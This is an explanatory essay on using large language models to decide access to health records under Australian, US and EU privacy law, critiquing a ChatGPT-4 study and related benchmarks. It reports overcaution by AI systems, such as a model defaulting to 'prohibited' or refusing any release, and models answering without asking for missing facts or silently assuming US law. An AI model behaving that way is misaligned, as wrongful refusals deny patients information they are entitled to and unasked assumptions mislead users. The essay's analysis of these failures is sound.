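# Using large language models to interpret privacy and health-records law

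## How a health-records access decision is made, and what a chatbot is asked to do

Patients, relatives, lawyers, employers and the police regularly ask to see health records held by clinics, hospitals, insurers and government agencies. Each request calls for an access decision, which is a choice to release all, part or none of a record to a given requester for a given purpose. Privacy and health-records laws govern that decision, and these laws overlap and vary from place to place. Some people who make these decisions now put the legal question to a general-purpose chatbot, a conversational product such as ChatGPT that was not designed specifically for legal work. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from probabilities. Researchers have tested ChatGPT-4 on Australian health-records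 law, and others have built LLMs into record systems.

### One phone call and seven questions

*When the police come calling* (Harry, 2021) describes a 2006 police visit to Mr Z, a man in Queensland, Australia, who had accused a neighbour of harassing him and damaging his property. The officers noted that he explained his complaint in an excited and at times paranoid way. A sergeant later asked Mr Z's general practitioner (GP), Dr Y, whether she thought he was psychotic. She replied that it was possible, but he needed further assessment.

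Whether she could lawfully say even that much depends on a chain of smaller questions:

1. Which law governs the request?
2. Does that law bind whoever holds the record?
3. Does it protect this information?
4. Who is asking, and why?
5. What is the default rule?
6. Which exceptions might apply, and on what conditions?
7. Does another law set a stricter rule?

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 governed the call and bound Dr Y. It covered her remark even though the remark was an opinion and she gave it orally. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, defines health information in *Introduction and key concepts* (2025) to include an opinion about someone's health. Under the same document's definitions, a provider discloses health information by making it accessible to anyone outside the organisation.

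The sergeant was asking, but Dr Y had not found out why. Mr Z had himself complained to the police, so he was not an obvious suspect, and the sergeant had not told her that he was one.

The default rule was against Dr Y. According to the OAIC's *Using or disclosing health information* (2019), a provider may disclose health information for the main purpose for which it collected that information, which here was treating Mr Z. Disclosure for any other purpose requires the patient's consent or an exception. Two exceptions seemed promising, one for disclosures that the provider reasonably believes are reasonably necessary for an enforcement body's enforcement activities, and one for serious threats to someone's life, health or safety. Dr Y argued that she had acted in good faith, and that a police officer who phones to ask whether a man is psychotic must have an urgent safety concern.

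The Privacy Commissioner rejected both arguments in 2015. The police are an enforcement body, but nothing suggested that this call related to an enforcement activity, and there was no warrant. Dr Y also could not have reasonably believed that Mr Z posed a serious and imminent threat, because she had treated him for two years and had barely questioned the police about their reasons. The Commissioner ordered her to apologise in writing and pay him $6,500. *Another Privacy Commissioner determination awarding compensation*, a note by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, highlights the Commissioner's remark about "the need for rigour in considering when it was permitted to disclose" such information.

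The Commissioner decided this case under an older set of principles, which Parliament replaced in March 2014. As the OAIC describes it, the current exception requires a serious threat, but the threat need not be imminent. The exception also applies only where getting the patient's consent would be unreasonable or impracticable. This matters for anyone who asks a chatbot about the case, because the 2015 decision and the current Act contain different tests for what looks like the same exception.

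On the seventh question, the OAIC warns that state or territory law may add requirements, and that a doctor's duty of confidentiality may affect whether she can make a disclosure that the Privacy Act allows.

### The laws that recur

The Privacy Act 1988 is a federal statute that, in health care, applies mainly to private-sector providers. The OAIC's examples of these include gyms, private schools and massage therapists. The Act's 13 Australian Privacy Principles limit disclosure in the way Dr Y discovered, and also give patients a right to see their own records.

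The My Health Records Act 2012 covers one national system. The OAIC's *About My Health Record* describes a My Health Record as an online summary of a person's medicines, allergies and medical history, which the providers treating that person can open unless the person has set access controls. In the compilation that the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) publishes, the Act deals with unauthorised collection, use and disclosure in sections 59 to 60, before it sets out what it authorises. According to the OAIC's *Handling information in a My Health Record*, most of the Act's rules stop applying once a clinic downloads the information to its own computer, and the Privacy Act and local law apply instead.

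Victoria's Health Records Act 2001 binds public and private bodies that handle health information in the state, including employers, crèches and the police, with no exemption for small businesses. The Victorian Department of Health's *Health Records Act* distinguishes "access", which patients can demand, from "disclosure", which an organisation makes voluntarily to a third party where the Act's principles or another law permit it. Patients can use the Act to demand their records from a private clinic, but they must apply under the state's Freedom of Information Act for records held by a public hospital.

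The HIPAA Privacy Rule is the US federal regulation on how health providers, insurers and their contractors may use and disclose identifiable health information. It directly binds "covered entities", which are health plans, clearing houses that convert health data into standard formats, and providers that send health information electronically in connection with standard transactions such as insurance claims. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), using email does not by itself make a provider a covered entity. The Rule forbids any disclosure that it does not permit or require, unless the patient authorises the disclosure in writing. It generally overrides contrary state law, except where the state law protects privacy more strongly.

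The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies to organisations that handle personal data in almost any sector. Article 9 prohibits processing health data, with ten exceptions that include explicit consent, providing health care, and protecting someone's life when the patient cannot consent. Member states may add conditions. A 2025 regulation, summarised in the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, gives people more control over their electronic health data.

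If the sergeant had phoned an American doctor, the seven questions would be the same, but the sixth would lead to different rules. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the wording of HIPAA's police exceptions. To help the police identify or locate a suspect, a doctor may disclose only items on a short list, such as name, blood type and type of injury. The list does not include an opinion about psychosis. Mr Z was, if anything, the suspected victim of a crime, and for victims the Rule normally requires the patient's agreement. A doctor who cannot get it because of incapacity or an emergency needs certain assurances from the officer, including that the police do not intend to use the information against the patient. Dr Y had neither agreement nor assurances. HIPAA's exception for threats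 still requires the threat to be both serious and imminent. She would probably have lost in the United States too, but for different reasons, and an explanation that mixed the two sets of reasons would be wrong in both countries.

### Permitted, required and forbidden

When the holder of a health record asks "Can I release this?", the law may forbid the release, require it, or permit it without requiring it. The OAIC says a provider must disclose information where a law requires it, but can decide whether to disclose where a law authorises it.

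Most exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it. HHS counts two situations in which the HIPAA Privacy Rule itself requires a covered entity to disclose: when patients (or their personal representatives) ask for their own information or for a list of past disclosures, and when HHS is investigating compliance. In all other cases the Rule at most permits disclosure, and any duty to disclose comes from another source, such as a court order or a statute on reporting child abuse. The OAIC gives an Australian example, in which the Health Insurance Act 1973 requires a radiologist to hand over certain imaging records when Medicare, the public insurer, asks for them. The Privacy Act permits this disclosure but does not create the duty. One therefore often has to read two laws together to find out whether a disclosure is compulsory.

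It is easy to mistake permission to disclose health information for a duty to disclose it. In *Privacy Implications of Contacting the At-Risk Relatives of Patients*, Tiller, Nowak and colleagues (2023) considered a hypothetical Australian case in which a genetics service writes to a patient's relative, with the patient's consent, about a possible inherited risk. They concluded that federal, state and territory law all allow the letter, but that no Australian statute or court has created a duty to send it. A chatbot that told the service it was obliged to write would be wrong, even if it had found the right provisions.

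Permission to disclose a record can also cover only part of it. Under HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, a covered entity must generally limit a disclosure to the information needed for its purpose. The standard does not apply to some disclosures, including those to patients themselves and those to another provider for treatment.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Dr Y made a wrongful disclosure by releasing information that the law required her to withhold. The Commissioner found that it had caused Mr Z distress and injured his feelings. No order could undo the disclosure to the police. In the United States, a covered entity also risks a fine, which in 2022 ranged from $127 to $63,973 per violation, and a person who knowingly breaks the Rule can go to prison.

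The opposite error, wrongful refusal, means withholding information that the requester is entitled or permitted to receive. It gets less attention, perhaps because refusing feels safe. A patient in Germany suspected that his dentist had made mistakes and asked for his records so he could pursue a claim against her. The dentist asked him to pay for the copy, as German law allowed. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles a patient to a first copy free of charge, without having to give reasons, as Inside Privacy's *CJEU Holds That GDPR Right of Access Overrules Local Laws* reports. A dentist who relied on the German rule alone would therefore have been wrong to charge for it.

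Australian law also limits when a provider can refuse a patient access to their records. The OAIC's *Giving access to health information* (2019) lists ten grounds for refusal, and embarrassment about what the notes say is not among them. Providers should normally respond within 30 days. According to Avant's *Information Commissioner clarifies doctors’ obligations to provide patient with access to records*, a provider cannot refuse on the ground that the patient already has copies from elsewhere. Avant's *Privacy Commissioner rules on psychiatrist’s refusal to provide patient access* explains that even a doctor who reasonably fears serious harm has to consider releasing part of the file.

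Refusing to disclose health information can be lawful and still harm the patient. The OAIC gives the example of a hospital treating a badly injured patient who cannot consent. The hospital asks the patient's GP for information it needs to treat him safely. The threat exception permits the GP to answer but does not require it. If the GP refused out of caution, the patient could die without the GP having breached the Privacy Act's disclosure rule. Counting only wrongful disclosures is therefore a poor way to evaluate a chatbot, because a program that replied "do not release" to every question would get a perfect score.

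### What an LLM does with the question

An LLM works through the seven questions only if its training or instructions lead it to write them out. Its input is the user's question, any hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and any documents supplied. From this it calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. Many current models use the same procedure to generate a long stretch of working before the answer.

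Suppose the answer so far reads "the doctor may tell the police only if the threat is serious and". The next word could easily be "imminent", because HIPAA and the 2015 decision about Dr Y both use the phrase "serious and imminent", and it may well appear often in the model's training data. But the sentence would then misstate current Australian law. The same process can produce a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact, such as a citation to a section that does not exist.

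Much therefore depends on where the legal text comes from. A model that answers from memory relies on patterns from its training. It has no copy of the statute to consult, and its training does not cover later amendments. If the user pastes the statute into the conversation, the model can work from the actual words, but the user has already answered the first of the seven questions by choosing which law to paste. Someone at a Melbourne clinic who pastes in the HIPAA Privacy Rule may get a careful analysis of a law that does not apply. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The search results then determine which law the model works from, and they may omit a relevant provision. Many chatbots can also search the web on their own, and users do not always notice whether an answer came from a search or from memory.

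The facts given to a chatbot also need care, because they may include private health information. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today that when patients upload their own records to a chatbot, HIPAA typically stops protecting that copy, because the company receiving it is not a covered entity. If a clinic receptionist pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot to ask whether the clinic may disclose them, that may itself be a disclosure under the OAIC's definition, depending on how much control the clinic keeps over the text. In the United States, a covered entity generally needs a contract with specified safeguards before an outside company handles identifiable records on its behalf. It is safer to describe the situation without anything that could identify the patient.

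### Explaining, advising and deciding

People use LLMs for access decisions in three ways, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

A practice manager might ask when a GP may talk to the police about a patient. This is a request to explain the law. The question isn't about a particular patient, so the reader still has to apply the answer to the facts. But an error can do lasting damage if it ends up in the clinic's written policy.

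Dr Y might instead have described the sergeant's call and asked the chatbot what to do. It would then be advising her, and the decision would remain hers. Under both Australian exceptions, she had to reasonably believe that the disclosure was necessary, and the OAIC says that providers must be able to justify such a belief by the standard of a reasonable and properly informed person. A chatbot's advice could help her form that belief, but she would have to justify it herself. Acting in good faith did not protect her in 2015, and relying on a chatbot in good faith seems unlikely to protect her either. The most useful advice from a chatbot would have been to ring the sergeant back and ask what the police were investigating.

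In the third use, the model makes the decision. Software releases or withholds the record based on the model's output, and nobody looks at the individual request. Some privacy laws treat such decisions separately, and Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, report that legislators increasingly set special rules for fully automated decisions. They add that a right to human review is hard to put into practice when nobody can fully follow the system's reasoning. If a records clerk approves every recommendation without reading the file, the model is in effect making the decision, regardless of the clinic's policy.

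## The test of ChatGPT-4 on Australian health-records law

In *GPT, ontology, and CAABAC*, Nowrozy, Ahmed and Wang (2025) made the most direct published attempt to have a general-purpose chatbot apply health-records statutes to access requests. They gave ChatGPT-4 three Australian Acts, described people who wanted to open a patient's record, and scored the replies. Their test does not support their conclusion that their system improves security by "accurately aligning access decisions with complex regulatory and situational requirements", mainly because they do not report comparing the replies with correct legal answers.

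The study is also old for research on language models. The journal PLOS ONE published it in January 2025, but Nowrozy, Ahmed and Wang (2024) had posted *GPT, Ontology, and CAABAC* as a preprint the previous March. Nowrozy's doctoral thesis, *A Security and Privacy Compliant Data Sharing Solution For Healthcare Data Ecosystems* (2024), dates the manuscript to July 2023. ChatGPT-4 is now several generations out of date, and current models might do much better on the same scenarios. The problems with the test's design would remain whichever model was tested.

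### Three Acts and no written rules

Many record systems use attribute-based access control, software that grants or denies access by fixed rules about the requester, the record and the circumstances. Nowrozy and colleagues argue that such rules are hard to manage in a hospital, where staff, patients and emergencies change constantly. Their alternative, GPT-Onto-CAABAC, combines GPT, the type of LLM behind ChatGPT, with an ontology (a formal map of concepts and the relations between them) and "context-aware" attribute-based access control. In their example of context-aware control, a nurse requests the medical history of a critically ill patient in an emergency room. The system grants her access after checking her role, her credentials, the sensitivity of the record and the urgency.

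The legal part of the system consisted of the Privacy Act 1988, the My Health Records Act 2012 and Victoria's Health Records Act 2001. Nowrozy and colleagues uploaded the Acts as PDFs through AskYourPDF, a plugin that let ChatGPT-4 work from a user's documents. Someone building an ontology would normally write down the concepts in the Acts (provider, patient, consent, emergency) and the rules connecting them. The researchers chose not to, because they consider explicit ontologies too rigid for health care. They say ChatGPT-4 formed an "implicit" ontology, embedded in its "attention and knowledge layers".

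This description is doubtful. The researchers used the commercial version of ChatGPT-4 and did not retrain it, so uploading the Acts could not have changed what the model had learned. At most, the plugin gave the model passages to read along with each question. A lawyer can find and correct a written rule that misstates the Act, but can't do that with an implicit ontology. The researchers say that they validated theirs "under human supervision", but they don't explain how. They also list Protégé, an ontology editor, among their tools, but don't explain what ontology there was to edit.

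The paper also leaves unclear which version of the Privacy Act the researchers uploaded. They list the two federal Acts as dated 1 September 2021 and the Victorian Act as dated 2 September 2022, in a column headed "Current Version". But their link for the Privacy Act, with the identifier C2014C00076, points to a compilation from 2014. The link for the My Health Records Act has an identifier from 2021, which matches the listed date. The Privacy Act link doesn't prove which PDF the researchers used, and the date in the table may be correct. If they used a 2014 text, it could contain either the current privacy principles or the older set that applied to Dr Y.

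### From a request to a decision

Nowrozy and colleagues set out their procedure as an algorithm:

1. Extract an ontology, *O*, from the legal texts and policies, *P*.
2. Turn the circumstances of the request, *C*, into a standard list of attributes, *A*, such as the requester's role and task.
3. Have the GPT model, *G*, make an initial decision, *D*, from *O* and *A*.
4. If *D* contains conflicts, have the model resolve them to produce a revised decision, *D′*. If it contains none, keep *D* as *D′*.
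5. Give *D′* to a person, who makes the final decision.

The researchers add an order of priority for the fourth step. The law outranks the circumstances and the attributes, and either of those can override the other within the limits of the law. This is sensible, but the researchers do not explain how to do it. They name a function for each step, such as *f*-resolution for the fourth, without defining it any further. In the prototype, a written description of the request supplied the attributes, and ChatGPT-4 did everything else up to the human sign-off. The model followed whatever order it happened to use in composing its reply, although the notation may suggest a program that applies rules in a fixed order.

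The researchers' sample prompt describes a Dr John Smith, who has a security clearance and wants the record of a patient, John Doe, for a clinical study, and ends with the question of whether access is granted. They list three kinds of possible output. The model might grant access with a reminder to keep the data confidential, refuse because access would be illegal, or recommend getting the patient's informed consent and an ethics committee's approval.

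The prompt omits most of the facts the answer depends on, including whether Doe has agreed, whether an ethics committee has approved the study, who holds the record, and whether the study needs to know Doe's name. It includes a security clearance, which has no obvious bearing on whether a researcher may see a patient's file. A good adviser would ask for the missing facts before answering, but asking for them is not among the three outputs. None of the sample outputs cites a section of an Act, so a records officer who was told "This is illegal" would not know which provision to check.

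The researchers do not say which of these outputs ChatGPT-4 gave. They also mention a custom prompt that supplied more context, but where the prompt should be, the published article has the drafting note "to give the example once we have it". One entry in the reference list is credited to "AuthorA" and "AuthorB", and another is titled "Title of the Differential Privacy in Healthcare Paper". These slips suggest that nobody checked the article closely before it was published, so a reader can't take much on trust, though they do not show that the results are wrong.

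### The 120 scenarios

Nowrozy and colleagues describe two datasets. One contained anonymised real-world health records, but they report no separate results for it. The other contained 120 invented scenarios, which they print in an appendix to the preprint. There are ten scenarios in each of 12 categories, and most categories cover a type of health worker.

The biggest problem with the study is the wording of these scenarios. All 40 scenarios in the first four categories assume that the requester has the patient's consent or the necessary permission. A typical one asks whether a dietitian can open a patient's My Health Record to plan a diet, with the patient's consent and while protecting the patient's privacy. It is hard to see how a model could get this wrong. Another 40 state who can have access instead of asking. A further 20 say that a pharmacist or a telemedicine provider needs the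 record, often adding that they must comply with the My Health Records Act. Only the last 20, on hospital support staff and "misleading situations", ask, without assuming permission, whether someone may see a record.

| Categories | Wording of the scenarios | Scores, as the researchers describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Allied health, consultants, direct care | Questions that assume consent or permission | Near-perfect |
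| Emergency services | Questions that assume consent or permission | Slightly lower |
| Home care, laboratory services, mental health | Statements that the worker can open the record | Lower |
| Patients and family | Statements of who can have access | High |
| Pharmacists, telemedicine | Statements that the worker needs the record | High for telemedicine; no separate comment on pharmacists |
| Hospital support staff, misleading situations | Open questions | Slightly lower |

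The researchers may have reworded the scenarios before giving them to ChatGPT-4. If they used them as printed, in most cases the model only had to confirm an answer that the scenario already gave.

The assumption of permission weakens the test most in the emergency scenarios. In one, a nurse caring for a patient who arrived unconscious wants to check for allergies. The hard legal question is whether she can open the record of a patient who cannot consent, but the scenario gives her "the necessary permissions", so the model does not have to answer it. In another, an ambulance technician has the consent of a critically injured patient.

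Some of the scenarios also contain doubtful law. In the ten on home care, the worker can open the record provided the patient has consented and the purpose is health care. If this means fresh consent each time, it is stricter than the OAIC's description of the system, in which treating providers have access unless the patient has set access controls. A model that applied this condition could wrongly advise a home nurse not to open a record that she is entitled to open. The family scenarios are inconsistent about permission. A spouse can see the record "provided they have the necessary permissions", but an adult child caring for an elderly parent can apparently see it without any.

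The "misleading" scenarios are better, because the model has to decide which facts matter. In one, a personal trainer wants to see a friend's record to design a workout. In another, a dentist wants to see a cousin's record before a dental procedure, though the dentist is not the patient's "primary healthcare provider". The cases look alike but probably have different answers, because the dentist is a healthcare provider about to treat the patient and the trainer is not a healthcare provider at all. The OAIC's description does not say that a provider must be the patient's main one to have access. The researchers do not publish the answers they expected. If they expected a refusal every time, they would have marked a wrongful refusal of the dentist as correct.

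The support-staff scenarios raise a similar difficulty. One is about whether a billing specialist can look at a sibling's electronic record to prepare a bill. The My Health Records Act governs if this means the national My Health Record, but the Privacy Act or Victorian law may govern if it means the hospital's own file. The scenario does not specify which, so a careful answer would have to cover both. The researchers had uploaded the Privacy Act and the Victorian Act, but none of the 120 scenarios mentions either, and the researchers discuss the results almost entirely in terms of the My Health Records Act. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether ChatGPT-4 could choose between the three Acts.

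### Full marks for a wrong answer

The researchers scored each reply on two criteria. "Context comprehension" measures how fully the model captured the legal and factual information in the scenario, and "recommendation effectiveness" measures how useful and practicable its advice was. A reply could get 0, 0.25 or 0.5 on each, for a total from 0 to 1.

| Score | Context comprehension | Recommendation effectiveness |
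|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails to capture the information | Not useful, or needs extensive human improvement |
| 0.25 | Captures part of it | Somewhat useful, needs moderate improvement |
| 0.5 | Captures all of it | Highly useful, needs little or no improvement |

A reply that scored 0 for comprehension automatically scored 0 for its recommendation. The maximum score for each category across the ten scenarios was 10 points.

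Neither criterion directly measures whether the legal conclusion is right. Suppose the model told an emergency doctor not to open an unconscious patient's My Health Record until a relative had agreed, and suggested phoning the next of kin. That reply would take in all the facts and give practical advice, but it would be wrong on the OAIC's account of the system, since the doctor is treating the patient. Its score for legal accuracy would depend on the scorer's knowledge of the law. A scorer who knew the advice was wrong would presumably give the recommendation a low mark, but one who didn't could give the reply full marks.

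Nowrozy and colleagues do not say who scored the model, how many scorers there were, or whether they agreed with each other. They mention no lawyers and no reference answers settled in advance for scoring the model. They say the model's recommendations on the misleading scenarios came close to "human expectations and legal standards", but not whose expectations these were or who determined the standards. The three researchers may have done the scoring themselves. Their biographies in the preprint describe careers in cybersecurity and computing and do not mention legal training.

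Adding the two marks together also hides information. A reply that showed full understanding of the scenario but gave useless advice would get 0.5, the same as a reply that was mediocre on both counts. The total doesn't show whether a model tends to release too much or refuse too much, which is what a clinic would most want to know before relying on it.

### Where the scores fell

The researchers present the category scores only as charts, without the numbers. They describe near-perfect results for allied health, consultants and direct care, and lower scores for emergency services, mental health, hospital support staff, home care, laboratory services and misleading situations. They call most of these drops slight.

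With ten scenarios in a category, a slight drop in the average score may not be meaningful. If one reply's score falls from 1 to 0.5, the average falls by 0.05. One or two such changes could produce a visible difference on a bar chart, and a different scorer might have found no difference.

The researchers nevertheless offer an explanation for each drop. They suggest that policies are less clear for emergency, mental health and support staff, and that personal relationships complicate the home care and misleading scenarios. These explanations are reasonable, and the researchers present them as guesses. Their explanation for the laboratory scores fits the scenarios less well. They suggest that the model may need more training on roles that require supervision, but none of the ten laboratory scenarios involves a trainee. The only scenarios about supervised trainees, a pharmacy intern and a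 pharmacy student, are in the pharmacy category. In all ten laboratory scenarios, the laboratory worker is the patient's partner, so a conflict of interest seems a likelier cause of the drop.

Both categories made up of open questions had lower scores. Scores also fell for the home care, laboratory and mental health scenarios, which state their answers outright, so having to work out the answer can't be the only reason ChatGPT-4 did worse. The scores may be too imprecise to explain in this way.

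### Percentages that nobody measured

Nowrozy and colleagues propose measuring compliance, conflict resolution and adaptability, but they report no measurements of any of the three. The article's figures of 95% for compliance and 80% for conflict resolution are worked examples, not test results. Compliance would be the share of decisions that follow the rules, such as 95 out of 100. Conflict resolution would be the share of conflicts resolved correctly, such as 40 out of 50. For adaptability, they suggest changing a rule and comparing the system's performance immediately afterwards with its performance about a month later.

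The article is unclear about what was measured and tested. The researchers say in one passage that they evaluated the system on accuracy, efficiency, adaptability and compliance, but in another they list accuracy and response time among the things they will measure in future. They also say that the invented scenarios included conflicting policies and abrupt changes in the law, but the printed scenarios contain no changes in the law. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the tests did not explicitly present any conflicts over access rights or consent that needed resolving, so the fourth step of their algorithm seems to have gone largely untested.

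The comparison with existing software has the same weakness. Nowrozy and colleagues say their system outperforms conventional ones, and support this with a table of ticks, triangles and crosses in which only their system gets a tick in every column. They did not report running the 120 scenarios through a conventional system, and they list a comparative analysis as future work. They also say they demonstrate how the system meets the requirements of the GDPR and HIPAA, although they had not uploaded either law.

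### Deciding in real time, or checking afterwards

The researchers give conflicting accounts of what the system is for. In a passage that does not appear in the preprint, they call real-time access decisions "a critical feature". But in both versions they say they use GPT for compliance checks and not for real-time decisions, because GPT can take too long to reply when a patient needs urgent care, and because conventional software is faster and has an established record of reliability.

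The restriction is the better guide to how to use the system. In a compliance check, the model reviews a decision that conventional software has already made to grant or refuse access. A mistake by the model would not release a record, but it could leave a wrongful disclosure undiscovered or lead a hospital to discipline a nurse who had acted lawfully.

The test did not examine compliance checking either. To do so, the researchers would have needed to give ChatGPT-4 both lawful and unlawful past decisions and count how many of the unlawful ones it found. They instead asked whether someone can see a record now, which is closer to advising a records officer before a release, another use they propose.

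Nowrozy and colleagues say that a health professional should review and sign off on each recommendation, and they rely on this final step to catch the model's mistakes, but the evaluation did not test it either. People inspected the replies only to score them, so there is no evidence on how often a busy clinician would notice a confidently worded but mistaken reading of the My Health Records Act. The researchers suggest a second review for cases where a person wrongly overrides the model, but nothing equivalent for cases where a person wrongly agrees with it. Wrongful agreement seems the more likely failure when the model's replies appear to show more legal knowledge than the reviewer has.

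### Hallucinations, changing answers and a missing plugin

Nowrozy and colleagues are more cautious when discussing the model's limits, warning that hallucinations could lead to decisions that break the law. They recommend checking replies against trusted sources, having colleagues review them, or combining the model with rule-based software. They do not report how many replies contained hallucinations. Since the scores do not depend on correct citations, a reply with an invented section number could have scored well.

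In pilot testing, ChatGPT-4 also gave slightly different replies to the same input. The paper describes these as mainly differences in wording, not meaning, but does not report how many prompts were repeated or how many times. Even a small change in wording can change a legal answer, as when "may disclose" becomes "must disclose".

Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's plugins with custom GPTs. Soares, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Semantic Engineering Assistant*, had the same problem with an ontology for agriculture and can no longer reproduce part of their method. The researchers who ran the health-records test also seem to have fallen behind schedule. The 2024 timetable in their article starts with pilot testing in the first three months and ends with deployment, but the article, published in January 2025, reports no pilot results.

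The scenarios are still available and would be easy to give to a current model. A useful rerun would first remove the assumed permissions and stated answers from the scenarios and specify who holds each record. Health lawyers would then write the correct answer to each scenario, citing the section of the law that supports it, before anyone saw the model's replies. This would not be a large job for 120 short scenarios, and scorers could then count wrongful disclosures and wrongful refusals separately.

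## Missing facts and the choice of governing law

A chatbot can read a section of an Act correctly and still give the wrong answer if the user left out a relevant fact or the section belongs to a law that doesn't apply. These errors happen before the model interprets any statute. They are hard to spot because a wrong reply reads just as well as a right one.

Suppose someone types, "A woman's employer wants the blood pressure readings we took last month. She hasn't signed anything. Does HIPAA stop us from sending them?" If "we" means a clinic that bills insurers electronically, the answer is yes, because the clinic is a covered entity and normally needs the woman's written authorisation. A gym that has no dealings with insurers is probably not a covered entity, so HIPAA would probably not stop it, though a state law might. If the gym is in Melbourne, HIPAA does not apply but Australia's Privacy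 Act does, so the gym would need the woman's consent or an exception.

The user's words are the same in all three cases. A careful adviser would ask what kind of organisation this is and where it is before saying anything about the law.

### Models that answer without asking

People without legal training leave out such facts because they don't know which ones matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, gave 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, two minutes to read about a real Chinese civil case. The students then described the case from memory to a legal assistant. Both groups wrote about the same amount, but the law students included 87% of the details the dispute depended on, while the others included only 68%. The sample was small, but the result is not surprising.

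The researchers then tested how three LLMs replied to incomplete descriptions. Only 4% to 7% of replies mentioned that essential details were missing. Another 34% to 41% simply predicted the verdict, and 20% to 32% gave generic advice without discussing how the missing details might affect it.

Models do better when they are told to ask for missing facts, but they still fall short. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues told ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to ask a question whenever a missing fact prevented them from answering. Claude Opus 5 was the best at distinguishing complete descriptions from incomplete ones, scoring 0.72 out of 1. When the researchers required a question, it asked at least one that was relevant and answerable in 74% of cases. After these exchanges, the models' predictions of the court's decision were still on average 24% worse, in relative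 terms, than when they had the full facts from the start.

These were Chinese civil disputes, and another LLM played the client. Health-records questions may be no easier, since they also depend on details a layperson wouldn't think to mention, such as whether a hospital is public or private.

A longer conversation may not solve the problem. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients for up to ten turns and then write a legal memo. The 461 cases came from China and the United States. The best model overall, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the relevant facts but met only 58% of the criteria legal experts set for follow-up questions. Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or volunteered little. A busy receptionist who types one line and wants a quick answer probably resembles those clients.

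### Letting the model say "not sure"

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that is meant to show which facts are missing from a description. For the GDPR, the system takes a model through the regulation provision by provision, and the model answers "yes", "no" or, if the description doesn't include the answer, "not sure". The system does not ask the model whether something is lawful.

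The system then applies fixed rules to turn these answers into a verdict. It checks first whether the GDPR applies, then special provisions such as those on health data and children's consent, then ordinary provisions such as the lawful grounds for using personal data, and last general principles. If two results conflict, the one earlier in this order prevails. The system also lists every provision marked "not sure", so a reader can see which missing facts might change the verdict. In the researchers' example, someone accepts ChatGPT's terms of use, which looks like valid consent, but if that person is a child under 13 living in the EU, a guardian has to authorise it.

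Li and colleagues tested the system on 628 GDPR cases and 600 EU AI Act cases from PrivaCI-Bench, a collection of real and invented cases with labelled outcomes. The AI Act regulates AI systems, so the GDPR results matter more to someone holding health records. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the eight models.

| Model | GDPR, asked directly | GDPR, with ContextLens | AI Act, asked directly | AI Act, with ContextLens |
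|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9 | 88.9 | 58.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 91.9 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 89.3 | 75.3 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 74.8 | 86.3 |

The researchers report the best overall performance yet on these cases, with GPT-4o-mini averaging 90% across the two laws. But the gain comes from the AI Act, for which they could adapt questions from an existing online compliance checker. On the GDPR, seven of the eight models did worse with ContextLens than without it. The scores also look less impressive given that a program that always answered "prohibited" would score 76% on the GDPR cases, since 478 of the 628 are labelled that way.

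Part of the problem is that the system returns "prohibited" whenever no provision clearly permits something. In one case, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and informed its users. One lawful ground would have been enough to permit the processing. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" on consent and found no other ground. It answered "not sure" on whether a contract made the processing necessary, because the description didn't say. The system therefore returned "prohibited" for a case that the dataset labels as permitted, although Li and colleagues concede that the label may be wrong.

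They defend the default by arguing that permitting a violation does much more damage than flagging something lawful. They also want a person to review prohibitions that rest on uncertainty. Their argument is weaker for health records, where a wrongful refusal can do more damage than a wrongful disclosure.

The list of missing facts may be more useful than the verdict. Three of the models found at least one gap in nearly every GDPR case and averaged about five to seven per case. Two graduate students with legal backgrounds checked a sample and almost always agreed that the gaps were real. But the models often disagreed about what was missing, and a records clerk can't tell from a list of seven open questions which one to ask first.

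There is some evidence that particular gaps in the facts lead to errors. On the GDPR's lawful grounds, GPT-4o-mini reported missing facts in 69% of the cases it got wrong and 40% of those it got right. The other two models showed little difference.

ContextLens can't fill the gaps it finds, because Li and colleagues assume that nobody is available to answer questions. They also set aside conflicts between laws, so their results don't show how to choose between the Privacy Act and a state Act.

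### The wrong country, or the wrong level of government

The user in the gym example at least mentioned HIPAA, but many questions name no law or country, so the model has to ask, cover several possibilities or guess. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese.

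With English prompts and no further instructions, 29% of replies from American models and 16% from Chinese models relied on US rules alone. Most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, the share relying on US rules rose to 75% across all seven models. Prompts in Chinese made the models more likely to use China's rules instead. This suggests that models are more likely to assume a country without saying so when a user demands a plain yes or no.

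A clinic would not normally ask its question as a four-word phrase. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used real questions that people had put to chatbots. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave answers with an unprompted American slant about 9% of the time. With web search, the overall rate rose to 13%, although Gemini improved. The questions also covered subjects like relationships and nutrition, where the country often makes no difference, so the rate for legal questions may well be higher.

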